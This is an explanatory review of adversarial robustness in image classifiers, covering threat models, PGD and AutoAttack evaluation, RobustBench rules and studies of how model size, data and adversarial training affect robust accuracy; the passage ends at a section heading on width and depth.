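# How the adversarial robustness of vision models changes with scale

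## What is robust accuracy, and how is it measured?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can make a network return a wrong label by choosing a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

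Neural networks get better at much of what they do when developers make them larger and train them on more data. To test whether their resistance to attack improves in the same way, researchers need a measure of resistance that is comparable across models, which is surprisingly hard to get.

### Threat models and norms

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. A robust accuracy figure means little without the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make.

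The standard evaluation assumes the worst case, a white-box attacker who has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Evaluations usually cap the size of the perturbation, and this cap is called the perturbation budget, written ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures size as the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm measures it as Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

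A digital colour image stores each pixel as red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. Programs usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, which is why ε is written as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, an attack can change a red value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, about 3% of the full range either way. With ε = 4/255, or roughly 0.0157, the range is 96 to 104. The attack can change every value in the image at once, raising some and lowering others.

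Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, has a thousand classes and more than a million training photographs, which models commonly process at 224 by 224 pixels. The customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the customary ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

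These budgets are conventions. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every allowed change. Later tests on people have called that assumption into question. The paper also describes robustness to these small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, since a model could have it and still fail on a rotated or recoloured image.

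### Adversarial training and PGD

The standard way to write down the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let x be an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The aim is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

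The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed change to an image that increases the loss most for a fixed model. The outer minimum is the defence, where weights are chosen to keep the loss after these changes low on average over images. In practice, adversarial training does this by attacking each batch of training images afresh and then updating the weights on the attacked copies. Standard training leaves out the inner maximum.

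Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The sign of the gradient ∇L indicates, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only this sign to move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value outside the allowed range.

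Suppose an "image" has three values, 100, 150 and 200, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, all in units of 1/255. The current perturbation is (+7, −3, 0) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02). Each value moves by 2 in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives (+9, −5, +2). The 9 exceeds the budget, so clipping reduces it to 8. The new perturbation is (+8, −5, +2) and the attacked image is 108, 145, 202. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so the third value moves as far as the second even though its gradient is a fifth the size. Training usually uses ten steps, which can move a value by up to 20, enough to cross the allowed interval from −8 to +8. The 20 in PGD-20 is the number of steps. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε, so it is weaker.

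### Why a weak attack flatters a model

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general (Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for networks with one layer), so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A different attack might still fool the model on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A weaker attack gives a looser bound and makes the model look more robust than it is.

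Plain PGD can fail to break a model even when the model is not robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. The first is the fixed step size, with which the loss tends to plateau after a few iterations, and more iterations do not help. The second is the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally maximises. Its gradient shrinks as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1, and when that probability rounds to exactly 1 in computer arithmetic, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any of its decisions. This kind of failure, in which a defence hides the gradient but leaves the vulnerability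 in place, is commonly called gradient masking (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026). More generally, PGD maximises a stand-in for misclassification, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that the mismatch between the two makes common attacks overestimate robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD that start with large steps, then halve the step size and resume from the best point so far when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss based on a ratio of differences between output scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that doesn't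 use gradients, so it still works where they have vanished. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model, whose designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, kept 89.48% accuracy at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 against the cross-entropy attack alone, but 0.00% against all four of AutoAttack's attacks together.

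AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once. The warning sign was that Square Attack, a black-box attack, had beaten the white-box attacks, which should not happen when gradients are informative. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

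### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a separate leaderboard for each dataset and norm. It uses the budgets given above, and the CIFAR-10 budgets also apply to CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but a hundred classes. RobustBench excludes designs that tend to make the attacks fail without improving the model. Eligible classifiers must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to their inputs. They must also be deterministic, because randomness makes gradients noisy and makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer. They can't run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is very hard or takes a very large amount of computation.

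Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained weights, and the organisers rerun the evaluation. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that lower figure as well. It also marks models trained on extra data, since Croce and colleagues regard such data as a clear advantage. These rules exclude some defences that may be good, which the organisers accept in order to have numbers they can trust.

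### What a training step costs

Many of the strongest models are trained with TRADES, a variant of the objective above that Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). TRADES takes the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for the largest difference an attack can cause between the model's output on that image and its output on a perturbed copy. The designer sets the weight on this penalty according to how much clean accuracy they will give up for robustness.

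Robust models usually lose some clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

Training a model to be robust also takes more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this in units of one forward pass, the computation that turns an image into an output. A standard training step takes about 3 units, 1 for the forward pass and about 2 for the backward pass, which computes the gradients for the weights. A training step using TRADES with ten PGD steps takes 27 units, nine times as many. Each PGD step takes a forward pass and a backward pass, but this backward pass takes only about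 1 unit because it only needs the gradient for the image, so ten steps take 20. The attack also needs the output on the clean image, which takes 1 more. The weight update takes the other 6, with 2 for forward passes on the clean and attacked images and 4 for a backward pass over both. Most of the total comes from the attack, so by the same count, using a single PGD step would reduce it to 9.

### Axes of scale and scaling laws

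"Scale" covers several quantities that can change independently. One is the size of the network, which depends on its depth (the number of layers) and its width (how many features each layer computes). WideResNet, the usual CIFAR-10 architecture, is labeled with both, so WideResNet-28-10 has depth 28 and is 10 times as wide as the base design. Increasing the width adds more parameters (adjustable weights) than increasing the depth by the same factor. In the models that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, making WideResNet-28-4 about three times as deep (WideResNet-82-4) raised the number of parameters from 6 million to 20 million, while making it three times as wide (WideResNet-28-12) raised it to 53 million.

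Data also has two dimensions, the number of different images and the total number the model processes, including repeats. A model that makes a hundred passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images processes 5 million images in total. Bartoldson and colleagues instead generated 5 million synthetic images and used each about once, with the same amount of compute.

Training compute, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations), depends on both model size and the number of images processed. Training these adversarial WideResNets takes about 7,822 operations per parameter per image, compared with the usual estimate of 6 per parameter per token (word fragment) for language models. Part of the gap comes from the 27 passes, and most of the rest arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

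A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss or accuracy from these quantities. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, p and q are constants that the fit determines. If p were 0.5, a model four times as large would halve the term A/N^p and leave the others alone. E is the irreducible loss, the part that the formula says no amount of scale removes. Everything then hangs on the constants, and they describe the dataset, budget and architecture behind the fit. Beyond the range of those runs the formula is an extrapolation.

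### Which figures can be compared

A robust accuracy without its dataset, norm, budget and attack is close to meaningless. Croce and Hein tested a classifier called JEM-0 at two ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10: it kept 42.55% at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255. The dataset matters about as much. On the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 models from one 2023 paper have 67.31% on CIFAR-10 and 38.77% on CIFAR-100, at the same budget. Averages over whole boards, which Bunzel calculated, differ just as widely:

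| Board | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The ImageNet models in the table are tested with half the perturbation budget used for the CIFAR-100 models, and the two leaderboards include different mixes of architectures and training data, so the table doesn't show that ImageNet models are more robust.

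Smaller differences in procedure also affect measured accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for their scaling-law fits because it needs much less compute than AutoAttack, and they estimated that it gives accuracies about 1 point higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced compute by dropping FAB and testing on a quarter of the images, among other changes. Its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's, a gap that can separate neighbouring entries near the top.

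## Do larger classifiers resist attack better without adversarial training?

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers show no advantage at the attack budgets researchers normally use, because small and large classifiers alike have a robust accuracy close to zero. When the budget is a fraction of the usual one, larger models in a family tend to be slightly more robust, but with enough exceptions that size alone doesn't reliably predict robustness.

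### Why the usual budgets show no difference

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested 49 ImageNet classifiers from 15 architecture families, all trained in nearly the same way so that the architectures could be compared. Its benchmark, RobustART, runs several attacks on each model at three budgets and counts the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. The table gives the results for two architectures under standard training. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, here 16 pixels wide. Mixer-B/16 also works on patches but has simpler layers.

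| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 8/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 66.662% | 0.000% | 0.063% | 22.259% |
| ViT-B/16, stronger training recipe | 75.132% | 0.000% | 0.035% | 18.693% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 62.598% | 0.000% | 0.099% | 19.857% |

The last three columns show one minus the attack success rate. Researchers usually calculate that rate over only the images a model classifies correctly before the attack, so these values are somewhat higher than robust accuracy would be. The budgets shown are for the ℓ∞ attacks. The stronger recipe, which makes heavy random changes to the training images, raised clean accuracy by more than 8 points but slightly lowered resistance to attack.

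A little arithmetic explains the zeros. Write m for the margin, the correct class's output score minus the runner-up's, and g for the gradient of m with respect to the pixel values. For small changes the margin moves almost in a straight line, so the worst perturbation within ε lowers it by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The label flips when that exceeds m, which puts the smallest successful perturbation at about

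$$\varepsilon^{*} \approx \frac{m}{\|g\|_1}.$$

An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the margin is 5, and moving one value across its whole range would change the margin by 0.005 on average. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 753 and ε* is about 0.0066, or 1.7/255. An attack of size 4/255 is more than twice as large as it needs to be to succeed, while one of size 0.5/255 lowers the margin by about 1.5 and fails. A larger network that doubled ε* to 3.4/255 would be more robust, but both networks would still misclassify this image under an attack of size 4/255.

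Nothing in standard training keeps ‖g‖₁ small. The training loss depends only on clean images and falls as the margin grows. Multiplying all the output scores by a constant greater than 1 increases the margin, but it also multiplies g by that constant, so ε* does not change.

### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

Measuring ε* itself avoids the problem of the zeros. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measured it for 18 ImageNet models with between 0.5 million and 144 million parameters. They ranged from AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, to NASNet, a 2017 design found by automated search. For each model, the group took the same 1,000 test images, dropped those the model already got wrong, and searched for the smallest perturbation that made the model return a randomly chosen wrong class. The attacks succeeded almost every time, so the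 study compared the models by how large a perturbation the attacks needed.

More accurate models needed smaller changes. For the ℓ∞ norm, Su and colleagues fitted

$$\text{distortion} = \big[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 6.2\,\big] \times 10^{-2},$$

with accuracy as a fraction. The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, which is 56.9% accurate, and about 0.011 for NASNet, at 82.7%. Each halving of the error rate costs about 0.02. (Forcing one particular wrong answer takes a larger change than forcing any wrong answer, so these distances look generous beside the budgets above.)

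The fit used only the six of 18 models that no other model beat on both accuracy and robustness, so it describes the best trade-off available in 2018, not how a typical model behaves. For example, MobileNet-0.50-160, a network for phones with 1.4 million parameters, was both inaccurate and easy to attack. The trend must also break down before about 88% accuracy, where the line reaches zero robustness, because a correctly classified image always takes some change to misclassify.

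Size explains little of this trend. AlexNet has 60 million parameters and Inception-ResNet-v2, also on the frontier, has 56 million, yet the formula gives AlexNet about two and a half times the distortion. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size, since models of one family had similar robustness whatever their depth. In three of the families (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception), deeper models were more accurate and also took slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations to fool. So accuracy trades off against robustness across designs, but making one design deeper doesn't seem to reduce its robustness.

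### Size within a family

RobustART compared more model families under matched training and found much the same result. In most families, including the ResNets, larger models were more robust to attacks limited to small perturbations. In three lightweight families designed for phones (MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2), larger models were not reliably more robust.

In EfficientNets, by contrast, robustness to ℓ∞ PGD fell as the models grew, while robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD rose. Tang and colleagues suspected that input size was the cause, because larger EfficientNets process larger images (224 pixels wide for the smallest version, 240 for the next and 260 for the one after). Their separate experiment on networks sampled from three large "supernets" supported this, as increasing the input size lowered adversarial robustness. The explanation also fits the arithmetic above. Under an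 ℓ∞ budget, an image with 35% more pixels allows 35% more total change, whereas extra pixels don't raise an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget.

Differences in robustness between designs can be larger than any of those above. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, two convolutional networks, have almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy. Under PGD at ℓ∞ ε = 0.5/255, WideResNet-101-2 scored 36.6% and RepVGG-B3 scored 23.7%.

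Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They attacked ResNets with 23 million to 965 million parameters, and ViTs with 86 million and 307 million. Each model had versions pretrained on about 1.3 million images (ImageNet), 12.8 million (ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes) or 300 million (JFT-300M, a private Google dataset), all then trained further on ImageNet. They used PGD with eight steps and a budget of one grey level, or 1/255, on 1,000 test images.

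Larger models tended to keep more accuracy under attack, but among those pretrained on JFT-300M the gains diminished beyond about 300 million parameters. The attack was also fairly weak. Each of its eight steps moves a pixel value by an eighth of a grey level, so the value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step pushes it in the same direction. AutoAttack might well have produced lower accuracies and a different scaling curve. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) reported in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* that a larger transformer such as ViT-L is not necessarily more robust.

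### Transformers and convolutional networks

Around 2021, several groups reported that transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these studies often compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a ViT-B, with about 86 million, and trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a 22-million-parameter vision transformer, training each for 100 passes over ImageNet. ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy on clean images and DeiT-S reached 76.8%.

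Under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, both fell to 0.0%. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so small that saving the attacked image in an 8-bit file would round the perturbation away. The measured advantage of 4.3 points would hardly hinder an attacker.

It may not come from the architecture either. DeiT-S was trained on images with strong random alterations, and ResNet-50 was not. Bai and colleagues showed that this can matter under a different threat model, in which the attacker pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. When they retrained the ResNet with two of the transformer's augmentations, one of which pastes pieces of one training image into another, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%.

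With training more closely matched, Tang and colleagues still found transformers more adversarially robust than convolutional networks overall, but the ranking depended on the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ PGD, DeiTs were more robust than ResNeXts (a family of convolutional networks) at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. The ranking also depended on the type of transformer. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows much as a convolution does, behaved more like a convolutional network and was easier to attack than ViT.

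Whether larger classifiers look more robust can depend on the perturbation budget, ε, so Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared models across a range of budgets in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest ε at which AutoAttack succeeds, then plotted each model's remaining accuracy at every ε. They attribute the conflicting results in earlier papers to differing budgets.

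Among the models with standard training, several of the more accurate ones, such as Swin-B, lost accuracy fastest as the perturbation budget grew. ViT-L resisted larger perturbations best. It was the largest network in that comparison, with 290 million parameters, but also among the less accurate, with 75.2% clean accuracy compared with Swin-B's 83.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute its resistance to a loss that changes more smoothly with the input. Their main plot has one model per family, so it can't separate the effects of size and design. Their statement that larger models are more robust is about adversarially trained models.

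### The effect of more training data

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure the effect of scale. It tested 36 existing vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some had learned from labelled images, some from images alone (like Meta's DINOv2), and some from images paired with captions from the web (like the CLIP family). All of them classified ImageNet pictures, and the study measured attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an attack alters them. A lower rate means the model is more robust.

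Fitted on its own, a tenfold increase in training images went with a drop of 3.16 percentage points in attack success. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a drop of 13.39 points. But developers tend to train large models on large datasets (the correlation between the two was 0.59), so each slope picks up part of the other's effect. Fitting both together gave

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

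The effect of data nearly vanishes in the joint fit, where going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion adds about 2 points, compared with about 13.5 in the separate fit.

The joint fit may underestimate the effect of data because it treats all images as equal. Two of the models share the CLIP ViT-L/14 architecture but were trained on different amounts of data, 400 million and 2.5 billion images, selected by the same curation method. The larger set lowered average attack success from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, which is close to the slope from the separate fit. This is only one pair, but it holds the network fixed, which the regression can only approximate.

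Data curation seems to matter as well. DINOv2-G, which Meta trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The joint formula gives about 20% for a model of that size trained on that much data. Two SigLIP models, which resemble CLIP, came close to DINOv2-G but were trained on about 155 times as much data.

### Worst case and average case

Zimmerli and colleagues call their changes black-box attacks, but none of them searches for a perturbation that fools a particular model on a particular image:

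- Random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, drawn afresh for each image.
- Two sets of geometric masks laid over the picture at preset opacities.
- Objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds.
- ImageNet-C, a standard set of corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths.
- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

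These tests measure how often a model fails on changes that were drawn at random or fixed in advance, which makes them average-case tests. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, because an image counts as a failure if a single perturbation succeeds. The closest the tests come to searching for such a perturbation is an analysis that reports the most damaging mask for each model, but the attacker still picks from a short list and applies the same mask to every image. The changes are also not bounded by an ε, and many are easy to see.

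In high dimensions, a network can be almost immune to random noise of a given size and still be defenceless against a chosen perturbation of the same size. The invented image from before has a margin of 5 and 150,528 values that each affect the margin by about 0.005. An attacker who moves every value by 4/255 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by about 11.8, which is more than enough to change the classification. If each value moves by 4/255 in a random direction instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the margin is then smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388, which makes it about 0.03.

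A larger model can do better against random changes to an image without doing better against an attacker. Suppose that, for every image, 1 in 100 allowed changes fools a small model and 1 in 1,000 fools a larger one. The larger model fails a tenth as often when changes are chosen at random, but both have a robust accuracy of zero against an attacker who can find the changes that fool them.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K can improve a model's performance on corrupted or unusual images while making it easier to attack. When Tang and colleagues pretrained ViT-B/16 this way, its score on ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted images, rose from 29.9 to 50.2, but pretraining lowered worst-case robustness to attack for both transformers and convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues found that the same pretraining raised Swin-B's average over ten test sets of ordinary, unusual and corrupted images from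 46.7% to 53.3%, but made Swin easier to attack. In their tests, ViT improved on both measures.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that more pretraining data helped against gradient attacks, which conflicts with the RobustART result. The difference may lie in the attacks, since they used a single eight-step PGD attack and RobustART counts the worst of several. Their results on model size diverge, as the arithmetic allows. For networks pretrained on JFT-300M, errors on corrupted and unusual images kept falling steadily with size, while the gains against PGD tailed off past 300 million parameters. PGD perturbations computed against one type of network did little more harm to another type than random ones might. Those computed against ViTs lowered ResNet accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and those computed against ResNets lowered ViT accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

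## How large must a model be for adversarial training to work?

Adversarial training has no fixed minimum model size, but a network that is too small can fail to learn anything from attacked images. Above that size, larger networks are usually more robust, though each doubling tends to add less than the one before. The training procedure matters at least as much as size. On ImageNet, better procedures and a small change to the first layers have raised robust accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points at the same model size, while a three- to fourfold increase in parameters has added 6 to 9.

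### The first experiments on size

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought adversarial training to ImageNet, using the convolutional network Inception v3. To vary its size, they multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. Each filter takes input from all the filters in the previous layer, so setting ρ to 2 roughly quadruples the number of weights. For each ρ, they trained one network normally and another with half of every batch replaced by attacked images. The attack took a single gradient step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

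Larger networks were also more accurate on clean images, so Kurakin and colleagues divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones. This ratio peaked at an intermediate size with standard training but kept rising with adversarial training, approaching 1 against one-step attacks at ρ = 2. Making the network two blocks of layers deeper also raised accuracy under the one-step attack, from 73.5% to 75.4% at ε = 2/255 and from 73.9% to 74.4% at 16/255.

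These networks had learned to resist one-step attacks but not much else. When the same attack took many small steps at ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained Inception was 3.0% accurate and the ordinary one 1.8%. Training on many-step attacks did not help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that much larger models might be needed for it to work.

A year later, Mądry and colleagues got many-step training to work on smaller datasets, and capacity was central to their explanation. On MNIST (handwritten digits), they started with a tiny network, with two filters in the first layer, four in the second and then 64 hidden units, and kept doubling it. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. They trained each network on clean images, on images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method, and on images attacked with PGD.

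When models were trained on clean images alone, extra capacity helped somewhat against one-step attacks, mostly at small budgets. Training on one-step attacks at the larger budgets gave no robustness to PGD at any model size. Kurakin and colleagues had already found the reason: the fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute its single step, and the resulting pattern is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. An Inception network that they trained and tested on this attack scored 88.7% on attacked images at ε = 8/255, but only 76.6% on clean ones.

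With PGD training, the loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% under standard training. At ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. The final MNIST network, four doublings larger than the tiny one, scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

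### Why a small network can learn nothing

Under PGD training, the smallest networks ended up assigning every image to the same class, although standard training could make the same networks accurate.

This can happen because adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy loss on attacked images. That loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignores the image and gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. No attack can raise that, because the output doesn't depend on the pixels. Suppose that a small network gets most clean images right, but PGD succeeds on 80% of them and pushes the probability of the correct class down to 0.01, a loss of 4.61. Even if the other 20% keep a probability of 0.9 (a loss of 0.11), the average loss is about 3.71, which is worse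 than if the network ignored the image. To get below 2.30, it has to classify a good share of images correctly under attack, and a small network may have no setting of its weights that does so.

Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why robustness takes more capacity. A straight line may separate two groups of points on a plane but still cut through the squares of half-width ε around them. Each square represents all the allowed perturbations of one image, so a robust boundary has to bend around whole squares, which takes a more complicated function.

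A collapse to one class can also come from unstable training, even when the network is large enough. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, trained ViT-B, with roughly 86 million parameters, against PGD on CIFAR-10 and got 10.00% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The gradients had exploded at the start of training. When they capped the gradient norm at 1, the same network reached 85.53% clean accuracy and 48.33% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255.

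That run started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. When trained from random weights, ViT-B reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its training images, so despite its size it was underfitting a dataset of 50,000 small images. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can fit attacked images, because the initial weights and the optimiser determine how much of its capacity training can use.

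### Depth on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) took up the question that Kurakin and colleagues left open. They trained ResNets on ImageNet against 30-step PGD and tested them with 2,000 steps, at ℓ∞ ε = 16/255, four times the usual perturbation limit. The attack targeted one randomly chosen class, so the reported accuracies are higher than an untargeted attack would give and aren't comparable with leaderboard scores.

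| Network (number = layers) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (targeted PGD-2000, ε = 16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy in adversarial training. In ordinary training, the same change added 0.5 points of clean accuracy, and the gains levelled off after about 200 layers. They concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training.

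Extra depth helped more under attack than in ordinary training, but the difference looks larger in percentage points than it is. An ordinary ResNet-152 classifies 78.9% of clean images correctly, so it has far less room to improve than a network at 42.2%. The extra depth removed about 4% of the remaining errors under attack and about 2% in ordinary training.

When adversarial training works poorly, the model's size may not be the cause. In the same experiments, Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and its accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 20.9%. When they removed the clean images and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose to 39.2%. That gain of 18.3 points is about four times the gain from making the network four times as deep.

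Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so in a mixed batch the shared statistics fit neither group well. Keeping separate statistics for the two groups brought robust accuracy back to 38.3% with the clean images still in the training set. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image on its own gave 39.0%. Batch normalisation uses stored averages at test time, and using them for the last ten passes over the training data as well raised the network trained only on attacked images from 39.2% to 42.2%. This change required no extra computation and improved robust accuracy more than going from 152 layers to 338 did.

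A weaker test would have hidden the harm from mixing clean images into training. Against only ten PGD steps, the network trained on the mixture scored 56.2%, higher than the 52.5% for the one trained only on attacked images. Mixing in clean images did no such harm at the smaller perturbation budget of ε = 8/255, perhaps because smaller perturbations leave clean and attacked images more alike.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended mixed batches with batch normalisation and trained with perturbation budgets up to 16/255. Their failure with many-step attacks may therefore have had more to do with their training setup than with the size of Inception v3, although ResNet-152 is also larger.

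### Width and depth on CIFAR-10

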